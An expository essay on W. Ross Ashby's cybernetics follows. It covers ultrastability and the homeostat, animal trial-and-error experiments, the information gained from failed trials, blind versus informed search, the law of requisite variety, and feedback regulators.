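# Trial and Error as a Source of Information for Control, and Its Limits

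## Adaptive systems, essential variables and the idea of trial and error

Trial and error is a way of controlling something without first knowing how it works. The learner tries one way of behaving, sees what happens, and changes to another if the result is bad. Animals learn this way, and engineers have built machines that do something similar. Trial and error became a subject of exact theory in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines that took shape in the 1940s, especially in the work of the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby. In *Design for a Brain*, Ashby (1952) built his theory around the example of a kitten that meets a fire for the first time.

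The kitten's first reactions are unpredictable. It may walk almost into the fire, spit at it, dab at it with a paw, try to sniff it, or crouch and stalk it like a mouse. The grown cat sits where the heat is moderate, moves nearer when the fire burns low, and jumps away when a hot coal falls out. So the behaviour changes, and it changes for the better, yet nothing inborn specifies the change in detail. Ashby's main evidence for this last claim is that training works in either direction. An experimenter can teach the same dog to salivate at a bell or not to, and the same rat to turn left or right in a maze. He added a count: about 50,000 genes in a human being against some ten thousand million nerve cells, which leaves far too few genes to spell out every connection. (Later counts put the genes lower and the nerve cells higher, so the argument has only gained.)

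Good behaviour is hard to assemble piece by piece. Ashby's example is an engine-driver who bends his elbow to close the throttle at a red light. If he crosses to the other side of the cab, the same movement opens it. Whether a nerve impulse is "correct" therefore depends on everything it connects to, including things outside the body. Ashby wanted to know what sort of machine could bring its parts into the right relation without anyone arranging them.

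### What has to stay within limits

Ashby needed a meaning of "better" that did not depend on what the kitten wants or what an onlooker thinks it ought to do, so he based it on survival. An *essential variable* is a quantity that must stay within limits for a system to survive or, if it is a machine, to count as working. Cutting a man's hair from four inches to one has little effect, but if his systolic blood pressure falls from 120 millimetres of mercury to 30, he will soon die. In principle, an experimenter can find a species' essential variables by changing each quantity in turn and observing whether it drifts back or the deviation grows until the animal has turned into something very different. A rough order of importance was enough for Ashby, who did not claim a sharp line between essential and inessential variables.

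Ashby defines behaviour as *adaptive* if it keeps the essential variables within their limits. For the kitten, the essential variable is its skin temperature. A kitten that walks into the fire fails to keep this within limits, and so does a cold kitten that sits on the far side of the room.

The *environment* is everything outside the system that affects it and is affected by its actions. In this example, it includes the fire and the kitten's position in front of it. Ashby drew this boundary by function rather than anatomy, so part of the body can belong to the environment. A child has to learn to chew without biting its tongue, so for the cerebral cortex the tongue is part of the environment, like the bread. A *disturbance* is any change that tends to push an essential variable towards or past its limits, such as the fire flaring up. The *regulator* is the part of the system whose actions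 keep the essential variables within their limits, in this case the nervous system and the muscles it drives.

Many regulators are inborn. Ashby gives the control of blood sugar as an example. When blood sugar falls below about 0.07 per cent, adrenaline prompts the liver to release glucose from its reserves, and when it rises above 0.18 per cent, the kidneys help remove the excess. The kitten has no inborn regulator for fires and must acquire one by learning.

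### Two feedback loops

A system has feedback when the effects of its actions influence what it does next. The kitten moves, the heat on its skin changes, the skin's nerve endings send different signals, and the kitten moves again. This is the fast loop. It runs constantly between organism and environment, and in the grown cat it works like a thermostat.

A loop of this kind can just as well make matters worse. In the gas thermostat that Ashby describes, six links lead from the temperature of a small capsule, through its expansion, a lever, a gas tap and the flow of gas, to the size of the flame and back to the temperature. If any one link is reversed, a hotter bath gets more gas. No part is then faulty by itself, because stability is a property of the combination. Ashby remarks that such a device, if assembled at random, would have only an even chance of being stable.

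An automatic pilot is an example of a system with only the fast loop. When it is properly connected, it responds to a roll to the right by moving the ailerons so that the aeroplane rolls back to the left. If the ailerons are connected the wrong way round, it pushes every small roll further in the same direction until the aeroplane crashes. The error reaches the mechanism, but it can change only how hard the mechanism pushes, not whether it pushes with or against the roll.

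Ashby's remedy is a second, slower loop that changes the internal settings governing how the organism responds to its surroundings. He called these settings "step-functions", meaning quantities that hold constant for a time and then jump. They stay as they are while every essential variable is within its limits. When a variable goes out of bounds, the settings jump to new values, which changes how the fast loop runs. If the variable stays out or soon goes out again, the settings keep jumping until they reach values that hold every essential variable within its limits. Ashby called such a system *ultrastable*. An ultrastable pilot with crossed ailerons would push the wrong way only until the roll passed a certain angle. It would then keep changing its connections until one set brought the aeroplane level.

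He also explained what he meant by trial and error. The organism makes trials only while something is wrong, and continues until one brings relief. Each trial lasts for a finite time. The next one is different, but not better or specially related to the last. A trial, then, is one way of behaving, kept up long enough for its effect on the essential variables to show. Even a failed trial is informative, if only because it rules out that way of behaving.

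The two loops correspond to two kinds of disturbance. In *A framework for adaptive behaviour*, a set of university lectures on Ashby's theory, Di Paolo (2006) distinguishes frequent small disturbances to a system's variables from occasional lasting changes in the conditions under which it operates. A flickering fire is a small disturbance that the cat's ordinary responses can handle. Moving the cat to a house with a different kind of stove would be a lasting change, and may require entirely new responses. An observer can regard the whole system as a single complicated regulator that copes with both, or as a simple regulator that occasionally reorganises itself. An observer who takes the second view will say that the system has learned.

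The slow loop greatly reduces how much the designer has to specify. To make an ordinary linear system of *n* variables stable, somebody has to adjust at least *n* quantities correctly, which means at least a thousand for a system of a thousand variables. Ashby estimated that an ultrastable system of any size needs only about six things specified. These include which variables count as essential and where the points at which the settings jump should lie relative to the limits of survival. Trials cannot supply this information, because without it nothing would mark a trial as a failure. Natural selection has to provide it in an animal, and the designer has to provide it in a machine.

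Di Paolo asks how a variable can be essential if it can go out of bounds without killing the animal. Ashby had at least a partial answer, which is that the variable has two sets of limits. The settings must begin to change when the variable reaches an inner limit, before it reaches the outer one, where the animal dies. For example, pain from hot skin comes well before a fatal burn. This explains how a variable can trigger a change and still be one that life depends on, but it makes the method depend on the margin between the limits. If the limits are too close together, or if a single step carries the animal across both, the slow loop has no time to act.

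### The homeostat

Ashby wanted more than a verbal argument, so he built a machine that fit the definition, the homeostat, and finished it in March 1948. He made its four units from Royal Air Force bomb-control gear. Each unit had a pivoted magnet on top that could swing to either side. The four magnets' angles of deviation from their central positions were the machine's main variables and also served as its essential variables.

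Each magnet carried a wire that dipped into a trough of water with an electrode at each end. As the magnet swung, the wire picked up a different voltage, and the unit put out a current roughly proportional to the swing. That current passed through coils in the other three units and pushed their magnets, and their currents pushed the first magnet in the same way. Before reaching its coil, each current went through one control that set its direction and another that set its strength. Each unit had four inputs (three from the others and one from itself) with two controls on each, so thirty-two quantities determined how the machine behaved. Under some values the magnets returned to the centre after a push, and under others they moved away from it faster and faster.

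The parts described so far make up the fast loop. For the slow loop, Ashby gave each unit a stepping switch with 25 positions, each of which put a different value into the circuit. He took the values from a published table of random numbers, so that nobody could say he had hidden the answers in the machine. Together, the four switches allowed 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations. When a magnet swung out to about 45 degrees, a relay closed and that unit's switch moved to the next position. A separate device interrupted the current at regular intervals, so the switch kept stepping until the magnet came back inside the limit, and then stayed where it was.

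One of the runs that Ashby reports used three units in a ring. He fixed the link from unit 3 to unit 1 so that magnet 1 moved the opposite way to magnet 3. He kept the link from 2 to 3 under his own hand and left the link from 1 to 2 to a stepping switch. Write +1 for a link that makes the next magnet move the same way and −1 for a link that makes it move the opposite way. The product of the three then shows whether a push comes back round the ring to oppose itself or to reinforce itself. (Sign is not everything, because the strengths matter too, but it is enough to follow this run.) At the start the product was

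(+1) × (+1) × (−1) = −1.

When Ashby pushed magnet 1 down, magnet 2 moved down with it, magnet 3 moved down with magnet 2, and magnet 3 drove magnet 1 back up. He then reversed the link from 2 to 3. The product of the links' signs became (+1) × (−1) × (−1) = +1, so each deviation grew and the machine became unstable. The switch began to step, and after some changes the machine was stable again. When Ashby pushed magnet 1 down a second time, magnet 2 went up. The switch had stopped at a value that reversed the link from 1 to 2, making the product (−1) × (−1) × (−1) = −1. This reversal compensated for Ashby's, although nothing in the machine represented the fault or its location.

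How long this took depended on chance. In a simpler run, with a single unit wired back to itself, the first new position worked after one reversal. After the next reversal, three positions failed before the fourth worked.

The most telling test used a complication that Ashby had not thought of when he built the machine. He joined two of the magnets with a light glass fibre so that they could only move together. The machine became unstable, stepped through new values and settled. When he removed the fibre, it became unstable again, because the values it had reached worked only with the fibre in place.

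Ashby reports a comparable experiment in which Roger Sperry cut the nerves to the muscles that bend and straighten a spider monkey's arm and rejoined them crosswise. The arm's movements were grossly uncoordinated at first but later became essentially normal. To explain this recovery by ultrastability, Ashby had to assume that clumsy movement in itself excites the monkey's brain enough to change its settings, which is plausible but not established by the surgical results. Di Paolo describes a later test in robots that steer towards light. The settings in their artificial nervous systems changed whenever a neuron's activity became too high or too low. When its left and right sensors were swapped, such a robot became internally unstable, its settings began to change, and it eventually steered towards the light again.

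The homeostat proves that a wholly mechanical device can correct a fault its builder did not foresee by making blind changes, provided that something stops the changes at the right moment. It does not prove that brains work this way. Ashby argued that they must. He reasoned that an animal that behaves regularly in one way and then regularly in another has to contain something that held constant, jumped, and held constant again, and that if the animal adapts by trial and error, the jumps have to come when it is in trouble. The second half of this argument assumes that animals adapt by trial and error in his strict sense, which building a machine cannot confirm.

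The homeostat was also an easy case. It was small, and random search through the settings of a much larger system can take too long to be useful. It did not store old solutions, so when earlier conditions returned it had to search again, as the glass fibre test showed. Failure also did it no harm. A magnet that reached the end of its swing stayed there while the switch moved to a new setting, whereas a kitten that makes a mistake near a fire can be burned.

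### Cats in boxes and a cell in a tube

Experimenters had studied trial and error in animals for half a century before the homeostat. For *Animal Intelligence* (1898), Edward Thorndike shut hungry cats one at a time in small crates with food in view outside. A cat could open the door by some simple act, such as pulling a loop of string or pressing a lever, but had no way of knowing which. It clawed, bit and squeezed at the bars until it happened to do the right thing. Thorndike timed each escape and put the cat back. Over repeated trials, the times fell unevenly from minutes to a few seconds as the useless movements dropped out. According to the psychologist Eliot Hearst, Thorndike and many others regarded these studies as the first deliberate and extended experiments on animal learning. The studies were also more careful than the simple textbook version suggests, since it leaves out multiple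 controls that Clark (2019) points to in *Comparative Psychology and the Objectification of Mind*.

Ashby took an example of trial and error from the psychologist O. H. Mowrer, who put a rat on an electrified grill with a pedal that stopped the shocks. The rat jumped, ran, squealed and bit the grill until it hit the pedal. After about ten trials, it usually went straight to the pedal. Ashby interpreted this as ultrastability. In his account, the shocks keep changing the connections in the rat's brain until those connections make the rat respond to a shock by pressing the pedal.

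Ashby's rule fits the cats' final behaviour better than the way they reached it. Under the rule, the process stops at the first success and keeps the setting that succeeded. Thorndike's cats improved over many successes, which looks more like a gradual shift in how likely each movement is. Thorndike's Law of Effect states that an act followed by satisfaction becomes more likely in the same situation. Barto (2003), in *Reinforcement Learning in Motor Control*, traces the modern idea of learning from reward to this law. He also reports that the Russian physiologist Nikolai Bernstein took a different view, holding that learning a skilled movement is an active search in which each attempt uses what earlier ones revealed about what to try next. On that view, the fourth item in Ashby's definition, that the next trial is only different and not better, describes the crudest form of trial and error,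 not the usual one.

Ashby thought the best introductory example was *Stentor*, a far simpler animal than a cat. It is a single-celled, trumpet-shaped pond animal that attaches its foot inside a tube and draws in food on currents of water. In work described in *Behavior of the Lower Organisms* (1906), the zoologist Herbert Spencer Jennings let a cloud of carmine grains drift into those currents. At first the animal carried on as usual and swallowed some of the grains. Then it bent to one side, often several times. If the grains still came, it threw them off by briefly reversing the beat of the fine hairs that drive the current. If that failed, it contracted into its tube for about half a minute, where it was safe but unable to feed. When it came out and met more carmine, it contracted again at once, without repeating the earlier responses. After ten or fifteen minutes of this, it contracted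 so violently that its foot broke loose, and it swam away to build a tube elsewhere.

Jennings was arguing against the physiologist Jacques Loeb, who explained the movements of such creatures as "tropisms", direct reactions to uneven stimulation by light, gravity or chemicals, much as a plant turns its leaves to the sun. *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells* describes their disagreement. On a simple version of Loeb's view, the same stimulus should produce the same response, but in *Stentor* it did not.

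Jennings's observations were long in doubt. A 1967 attempt to repeat them failed, but according to Scientific American the team had used the wrong species, one that strongly prefers swimming to sitting in a tube. For *A Complex Hierarchy of Avoidance Behaviors in a Single-Cell Eukaryote*, Dexter, Prabakaran and Gunawardena (2019) filmed the right species, *Stentor roeseli*, and confirmed that it has a hierarchy of avoidance reactions. They also found that an individual animal's choice between contracting and letting go resembles the toss of a fair coin.

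Both halves of that result bear on Ashby's reading. The coin toss is the kind of undirected change he had in mind, but the hierarchy is not. Bending aside takes the animal almost no effort, contracting makes it miss a meal, and leaving means losing its tube. *Stentor* usually tries the less disruptive responses first. The individual does not start from ignorance, because part of the search has already taken place over generations and it inherits the result as a useful order of trials.

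### How far systems settle of their own accord

Ashby came to think that ultrastability was one instance of something much more general. In the 1960 second edition of his book, he wrote of all isolated systems whose present state determines their next one that "from whatever state they have initially, they go towards states of equilibrium". The statistician Cosma Shalizi admires the book but thinks this claim is too strong, and his online notebook *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972* gives chaotic Hamiltonian systems as a counterexample. A Hamiltonian system obeys the laws of mechanics without friction, so its energy stays constant. If it is also chaotic, it can move through essentially all the states available to it and never come to rest.

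Shalizi would rewrite the theory in modern terms, replacing "equilibrium" with "attractor", and show where the results break down. An attractor is a set of states that a system approaches from nearby and then does not leave. It may be a single resting point, a cycle that repeats forever, or a tangled region in which the motion never repeats. This covers many systems that Ashby's wording does not. Frictionless systems have no attractors in this sense, so the theory also needs some restriction on the kind of system it applies to.

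The objection is correct, and it weakens Ashby's general philosophy more than it weakens the homeostat. An ultrastable system's settings stop changing when its essential variables stop crossing their limits, whether the system comes to rest or circles inside those limits forever. Ashby partly recognised this in 1952. He admitted that one could devise odd, unstable patterns of behaviour that the process would still keep, but he left the difficulty for later.

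Adaptation is not guaranteed, however. The slow loop succeeds only if at least one available setting keeps the essential variables within bounds in this particular environment, the changes reach that setting, and the environment stays stable long enough for the setting to keep working. None of these conditions follows from the laws of dynamics. Jennings had been more careful decades earlier, when he wrote of his animals that continued change would finally bring relief, "provided such a condition exists".

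## What a trial tells the system

In one of Ashby's runs with a single homeostat unit, the switch passed through three positions that failed before it reached a fourth that made the machine stable, as Ashby wanted. The three failures can look like wasted time, since a machine with more built-in knowledge would have gone straight to the fourth position. On this view, trial and error is a poor substitute for knowledge.

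We can also treat the failures as observations. Before the first trial, any position on the switch might have worked. Three failures ruled out three positions, and nobody had worked out beforehand that those positions would fail. An engineer who wanted to know how the rewired unit behaved would have run much the same tests on purpose and recorded the failures as carefully as the success.

A failure can be described as only a missed success, which suggests trying again. The same event can also be described as an observation, and then it matters how much each trial can rule out and whether any part of the system stores the result.

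### Ashby's notes on trials and information

Ashby (1953), in *Volume 18 of W. Ross Ashby's Journal*, took the second view. The volume continues into 1954, and he summed up one entry from that year as "Trials are good, for they bring information." He had been near the idea for a long time. The index to his journals lists a page under "Trial and error" that is labelled "optimal method" and dates from 1941, seven years before Claude Shannon published the mathematical theory of information. In 1953 he filed a note on adaptation under "maximal likelihood", a statistical method that estimates an unknown by choosing the value that makes the observed data most probable. This suggests that he had begun to think of an adapting animal as something like a statistician estimating a quantity. The 1954 entry refers to a later page that he labelled "The strategy of putting questions".

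In an earlier note in the same volume, written in 1953, Ashby described a limit on what trials can achieve. "If the environment offers constraint, the cortex can profit", he wrote. By constraint he meant any regularity that makes fewer things happen than could happen. He added that without constraint, the cortex can do no better than search at random.

The idea also changes the emphasis of *Design for a Brain*. The first edition described a trial mainly by how it relates to other trials. The summary of the 1960 edition, reproduced in Shalizi's *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*, is about where the adaptation comes from. Ashby wrote there that the genes can provide a mechanism which, when an environment acts on it, will "tend to adapt to that particular environment". If a grown cat's behaviour suits one particular fire, something about that fire must have affected the cat's nervous system during its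 life. In Ashby's theory, this happens through trials.

### Sixteen settings, one of which works

One can calculate how much information a trial contributes. Suppose a machine has four two-way switches, and so 2⁴ = 16 possible settings. Exactly one setting makes it run, and nothing indicates which. A lamp lights whenever the machine runs, and only then.

Shannon's measure of uncertainty is

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*,

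where *p* is the probability of each possibility and the sum runs over all of them. For *N* equally likely possibilities this comes to log₂ *N*, so here the uncertainty is log₂ 16 = 4 bits. The information in a trial is the amount by which one can expect it to reduce the uncertainty:

*I* = *H*(before) − [*P*(pass) × *H*(after a pass) + *P*(fail) × *H*(after a failure)].

On the first trial, a pass has a probability of 1/16 and leaves no uncertainty. A failure has a probability of 15/16 and leaves fifteen equally likely settings, or log₂ 15 ≈ 3.907 bits. The information is therefore

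*I* = 4 − (1/16 × 0 + 15/16 × 3.907) ≈ 0.34 bits.

That is about a twelfth of the 4 bits needed, averaged over two very unequal results. A pass would yield all 4 bits, while a failure yields only 4 − 3.907, or about 0.09. Nearly three-quarters of the 0.34 comes from the small chance of success. So Ashby's remark is only barely true of a first failure.

Later failures give more information, provided that the system keeps a record of which settings have failed. The eighth failure reduces nine candidates to eight, which gives 0.17 bits, and the fifteenth reduces two to one, which gives a whole bit. Fifteen different failures add up to 4 bits, the same as a success on the first trial, because the remaining setting must be the right one even though nobody has tried it.

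The number of trials needed to find the one right setting among sixteen depends on whether the searcher remembers its failures. If it never repeats a setting, the right one is equally likely to come up on any trial from the first to the sixteenth, so the average is (1 + 2 + … + 16)/16 = 8.5 trials. If it forgets its failures and picks at random each time, every trial has the same 1/16 chance of success, so the average is 16 trials and there is no upper limit. About 36 per cent of such searches have not found the right setting after sixteen trials.

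A better kind of test would shorten the search more than a better memory would. If each switch had a meter showing whether it was in the right position, regardless of the other three, checking the first switch would rule out eight of the sixteen settings whatever the result, which is one bit of information. The second check would leave four candidates, the third two and the fourth one, so four tests would always be enough. Each check would give more information than a trial with the lamp usually does, because the meter's two results are equally likely, whereas the lamp almost always stays dark.

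Memory helps only because the right setting stays the same from one trial to the next. If it moved at random after every trial, a setting that had just failed would be as good a choice as any other, and the careful searcher would need 16 trials on average, the same as the forgetful one. The unchanging setting is a simple case of the constraint in Ashby's note. Similarly, he wrote in 1954 that learning is worthwhile only if the disturbance will be repeated.

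Failures can also show that the search is hopeless. Jennings's proviso, that there must be some condition that brings relief, applies here too. Suppose there is only an even chance that any of the sixteen settings works. After eight different failures, the chance that a working setting exists has fallen from a half to a third, and after sixteen it is zero. A searcher that records its failures can then stop and look for another remedy, but one that forgets them will keep trying the same settings indefinitely.

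The 4 bits measure the uncertainty of an observer who knows how the machine works and which trials it has made. The machine doesn't need to contain any probabilities, and the homeostat had none. The machine itself benefits from a trial only if the result changes something inside it.

### Blind variation, informed search and the thermostat

People use "trial and error" for processes that handle failures very differently. In 1960 the psychologist Donald Campbell wrote of "blind variation and selective retention". Variation is blind in his sense if the chance of trying something does not depend on whether it will work. Selective retention keeps what succeeds. *The trial-and-error method*, a page from the Principia Cybernetica project, equates this mechanism with Karl Popper's trial and error-elimination in the philosophy of science and with "generate and test" in Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's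 theory of problem solving.

The simplest form of blind variation is the search that takes 16 trials, which keeps only the success. But a blind search need not forget its failures, as the homeostat shows. The switch in a single unit stepped through its positions in a fixed order, so it could not return to a failed position until it had gone all the way round. The search was blind because the order had nothing to do with what would work. The unit kept no list of failures, but the switch's current position served the same purpose until the search ended.

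Campbell extended the idea to creative thought, and Ashby noted in his journal in 1960 that "Campbell won't allow 'genius'". Ashby had made a similar argument himself in "Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier" (1956), where he wrote that producing new ideas is easy and that people admire geniuses for the wrong thing. His example is a child who doodles the equation cos²*x* + sin²*x* = 1. The equation has 13 symbols, and if each could have been any of 50, picking it out takes about 73 bits. Yet random processes produce it constantly. Ashby calculated that if the left and right turns of the molecules in a cubic centimetre of air are coded as binary digits, they spell out the equation more than a hundred thousand times a second. The child is not a mathematician, because he will just as readily write that the sum is 2. When he learns some mathematics, he stops producing the wrong versions, and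 the 73 bits measure that elimination.

This is a good argument that variation alone is worth little, but it does not show that variation in real searches is blind. *The trial-and-error method* drops the word "blind" for this reason, pointing out that people solving problems often make informed and guided choices. It argues that even in biology, the success of evolutionary theory shows only that blind variation would be enough, not that variation is in fact blind.

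Bernstein contrasted informed search with the behaviourists' undirected search, and Barto quotes the phrase "gradient extrapolation" for the informed kind. A learner samples different movements, notices which direction improves the results, and goes further in that direction on the next attempt. A failure then does more than rule out one movement. If throwing a ball slightly harder brings it closer to the hoop, a miss is also evidence about a range of throws the player has never made.

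Such a search needs graded results, and it needs similar actions to have similar effects. The machine with sixteen settings and a single lamp meets neither condition. The lamp stays dark whether one switch is wrong or all four are, so the results give no direction for improvement, and the best policy is never to repeat a failed setting. Bernstein's objection to blind search therefore does not apply to a combination lock, but it is sound for most bodily movements, where the muscles and the world vary smoothly.

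Informed search can still have a random part. Barto describes a component for artificial neural networks, devised by Gullapalli in 1990, that computes an output from its inputs and then adds a random number, usually a small one, so that each attempt differs a little from the last. The component shifts its future outputs towards the value it tried if the result is good, and away from it if the result is bad. It reduces the random part as it learns. Lipitkas and colleagues used such components in 1993 to train a simulated arm to reach for a target. Each movement depended on six numbers, and the score was lower the further the hand ended up from the target. After a few thousand movements the arm reached with reasonable accuracy, including between points it had not practised. The random number in each attempt does not depend on earlier results, as in Campbell's description, but the value it is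 added to depends on everything tried so far, as in Bernstein's.

A thermostat belongs somewhere else again. It measures an error, the gap between the actual and the desired temperature, and acts to reduce it. It receives information every time it does so, and it uses that information well, but it responds to the thousandth cold night exactly as it did to the first. Barto separates feedback that guides the present action from feedback that improves later ones, and adds that a single signal can serve both purposes. The heat on the kitten's skin makes it draw back now and may also change how it approaches the fire tomorrow. In a thermostat, only the first of these happens. (In writing on machine learning, "error correction" often means something different, namely learning from examples that come with the right answer. That is a form of learning, and a thermostat does not do it.)

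The maggot that Staddon describes falls between the thermostat and the kitten. A maggot that avoids light swings its head from side to side as it begins to crawl, compares the brightness on the two sides, and moves towards the darker one. If an experimenter turns on an overhead lamp whenever it swings one way and turns it off whenever it swings the other, the maggot heads in the direction that went with the dark. Each swing works as a trial, and the animal uses the result for its next movement but needs no long-term memory to do so.

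Ashby noted in 1953 that the homeostat's stepping and the smooth return of a stable system are "two extremes of a continuous scale", and that a series of intermediate machines could turn the homeostat's slow loop into a thermostat. *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (Ashby, 1956) also covers random and determinate regulation in the same chapter, on the error-controlled regulator. His claim of continuity seems right as a description of motion, since both machines keep changing until they reach a state that they do not leave. In practice, they differ in how long the result lasts and what it affects. A thermostat's valve moves again with the next change in the weather, while the homeostat's switches stay put and determine how the magnets respond to every later push.

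### Whether a machine that merely stops has gathered information

A sceptic can object that the homeostat gathers no information. It keeps no record of the environment and makes no predictions about it. It changes until it is stable and then stops, much as a ball rolls around in a bowl until it settles at the bottom.

The environment helps determine where the machine stops. Ashby called this a "power of veto" in the intelligence-amplifier paper. If two systems act on each other, the pair can come to rest only in a state in which each of them can rest, so each rules out some of the other's resting states. When the homeostat tried a setting that did not suit its surroundings, their effect on its magnets drove it out of that setting. It finally kept a setting that those particular surroundings did not disturb. Ashby's test with the glass fibre is good evidence for this, since the machine kept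 values that worked only with the fibre in place.

We can measure this dependence in bits by imagining copies of one machine in sixteen environments, where each environment requires a different one of the machine's sixteen settings. At the start, each copy has a random setting, which reveals nothing about its environment. Once all the copies have stopped, each copy's setting identifies its environment completely, which is 4 bits of information. If instead four settings work in each environment and each setting works in four environments, reading the setting narrows the sixteen environments to four, which is 2 bits. If every setting works everywhere, each copy stops immediately and its setting reveals nothing. The sceptic is right about this last machine, since it stops without its setting carrying any information. How much information a setting carries depends on how many other settings would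 have failed in that environment.

The point is easy to miss when watching only one copy. Somebody who watches a single homeostat sees many possible settings give way to one, which Ashby described in 1953 as diversity changing to unity, and may conclude that the machine has simply run down. But "the observer who sees all sees unity changing to diversity", he wrote, because the identical machines become different from each other, each in a way that matches its surroundings.

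A second objection is that the designer put the answers in, if only by supplying the table of random numbers. Ashby answered that the designer could replace the table with a noisy vacuum tube, which would supply endless variation that nobody had chosen. The designer would still have specified what counts as success, but that choice can be much smaller than the one the machine makes. Ashby compares this to a man who needs a plumber and decides between the only two he knows, a choice of one bit. His secretary then finds the plumber's number among 50,000 in the directory, a choice of 15.6 bits. The introduction to the reprint concludes that the real designer of such a machine is the combination of its builder and the environment that sends it information.

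The size of the homeostat's choice depends only on the fraction of combinations that worked, so the total number of combinations can overstate it. If only one of the hundreds of thousands of combinations had worked, the choice would have been more than 18 bits. If one in four worked, it was 2 bits. Ashby's short runs, in which the machine sometimes succeeded at the first or fourth attempt, are closer to the 2-bit case.

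The resting place of the ball in the bowl also depends on the bowl's shape, and in that sense it too carries information. Information of this kind is very common, which is a fair complaint if somebody uses the word to suggest understanding. The homeostat differs from the ball in that its resting place goes on to govern its behaviour. Ashby was not always sure how much to claim. He wrote in 1953 that the homeostat does not amplify, then reversed this in 1954. That year he also noted that set theory could describe machines without the idea of information. One can restate the whole reply, without losing any of the argument, as a claim about which settings remain in which environments.

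### What the retained setting does not contain

Two of the sixteen-setting machines have both stopped at setting 7, one on its first trial and the other on its fifteenth. If they keep only the setting that worked, they are now identical. An observer who recorded the second machine's trials would have learned that fourteen settings fail, but the machine itself has no record of this.

A pass-or-fail result also does not show which part of a setting was at fault. Barto calls this the structural credit assignment problem, the difficulty of working out which components of a complicated action deserve the credit or blame for its single score. Even an exact measurement of the error may not help. Someone whose hand stops two inches to the left of a cup knows exactly how far off it was, but may still not know which muscles to use differently. One solution is to learn a model of how muscle commands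 affect the hand's position, and use it to work backwards from the miss. According to Barto, methods that do this extract more information from each attempt than reinforcement learning does, although in some problems the right action is easier to learn than the model.

Finally, the information is specific to the goal. Suppose that each of the sixteen settings brings a room to a different temperature, that the goal is 20 degrees, and that the search succeeds on the ninth trial. A system that recorded only passes and failures can now produce 20 degrees. If the goal then changes to one of the other fifteen temperatures, the eight failures are no help, because they show only that those settings did not give 20. If the system had recorded the temperature on each of the same nine trials, there would be an 8 in 15 chance that it had already found the new setting.

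## How much information control requires

Trials can supply information, but whether a system needs them depends on how much it has to know in order to regulate, and on where else it could get that knowledge. The argument that trials can be necessary has four steps:

1. To keep its essential variables within limits, a system must match its actions to the disturbances.
2. Matching requires information about the disturbances and about how the environment responds to the system's actions.
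3. At the start, the system lacks some of this information.
4. Whatever inheritance, passive observation and instruction do not supply must come from trials.

Each step has exceptions, and the exceptions limit the conclusion.

### Matching actions to disturbances

Suppose a room would stay at 20 degrees without any draught or heating. A draught lowers the temperature by 0 to 5 degrees, and a heater can raise it by 0, 2 or 4. The table gives the resulting temperature for every combination.

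| Drop caused by the draught | Heater off | Heater low (+2) | Heater high (+4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 22 | 24 |
| 1 | 19 | 21 | 23 |
| 2 | 18 | 20 | 22 |
| 3 | 17 | 19 | 21 |
| 4 | 16 | 18 | 20 |
| 5 | 15 | 17 | 19 |

Each column contains six different temperatures, so if the heater always stays at one setting, the room has a different temperature in each kind of weather. Any given temperature appears at most once per column, and so at most three times in the table. Any way of running the heater must therefore produce at least 6/3 = 2 different temperatures across the six kinds of weather. The best policy achieves this minimum by keeping the heater off for drops of 0 and 1, low for 2 and 3, and high for 4 and 5, so the room is always at 20 or 19.

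Ashby called the general rule the law of requisite variety and gave it a chapter of *An Introduction to Cybernetics*. If no single response makes two different disturbances end in the same outcome, then

number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances / number of responses.

Taking logarithms turns the division into a subtraction. Here the disturbances have a variety of log₂ 6 ≈ 2.58 bits and the responses log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits, which leaves at least 1 bit of variety in the temperature. Three heater settings are enough if the occupant can tolerate both 19 and 20 degrees, but the heater needs six if only 20 is acceptable.

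Having enough responses does not help a regulator that cannot tell which one to use. Suppose its only sensor shows whether the drop is greater than 2 degrees, which gives at most one bit. The regulator can then use only two of its three settings, one for each reading, and the room will take at least four different temperatures. The regulator also has to know what its actions do. If the three switch positions control the three heat levels in an unknown order, there are 3! = 6 possible orders, and the regulator lacks 2.58 bits even if it measures the draught perfectly.

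The regulator needs information about the draught every time the draught changes, but it has to learn the wiring only when somebody alters the wiring. Ashby's slow loop does this learning.

The law depends on its condition about the columns. Shutters that block the draught would add a column containing 20 six times, and a regulator that kept them closed would need no information about the weather. A tortoise's shell works much like this against many kinds of attack. So the first step of the argument holds only for disturbances that a system cannot simply block.

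### Regulators that act only on errors

A temperature regulator can measure cold draughts directly, or it can measure only the temperature and react when that is wrong. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) illustrates the difference with a cow. A centre in the cow's brain makes the muscles and liver produce more heat, but only after the blood has cooled. When an experimenter blows ice-cold air past the animal, the temperature in its brain rises without first falling, because nerves in the skin have already detected the cold. The centre that reacts to cooled blood acts only as a reserve.

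A regulator that acts only on errors cannot be perfect, because some of the disturbance must affect the outcome before the regulator can respond. If a thermostat of this kind held the temperature exactly constant, it would receive the same signal in all weather and always respond in the same way. But a constant response cannot offset changes in the weather, so the temperature would vary.

The remaining error can be very small, however. Suppose the heater adds *k* degrees for every degree by which the room is still too cold. If the draught takes away *d* degrees, the remaining error *e* satisfies *e* = *d* − *ke*, so

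*e* = *d*/(1 + *k*).

With *k* = 99, a 5-degree draught leaves an error of 0.05 degrees. If the heater delivers *g* times the intended heat, the error becomes *d*/(1 + *gk*). At half the intended strength it is about 0.1 degrees, and at double strength about 0.025. A regulator that measured the draught and sent exactly the heat it calculated would leave the room 2.5 degrees too cold with the half-strength heater.

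Strong feedback is hard to reconcile with the claim that regulation requires information about how the environment responds, because it works well with hardly any. Engineers use it widely for this reason. Conant and Ashby call control by errors "primitive and demonstrably inferior", but they are comparing it with a regulator that has information about both the causes and their effects. Reacting to errors works much better when a regulator has poor information about its heater's strength.

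Feedback still requires some information about the heater. If *g* is negative, the heater cools the room when it should warm it, and feedback increases the error, as in the automatic pilot with crossed ailerons. Delay also limits how strongly the regulator can respond. Suppose the regulator adjusts the heater in steps, each proportional to the latest error, and each adjustment takes effect only by the next measurement. Each step then changes an error *x* into (1 − *gk*)*x*, so the error shrinks only if *gk* lies between 0 and 2. With *k* = 99 and *g* = 1, each error would be 98 times as large as the last, in the opposite direction. The designer therefore needs much less than a full description of the room, but must know the sign of the heater's effect, an upper limit on its strength, and the approximate delay.

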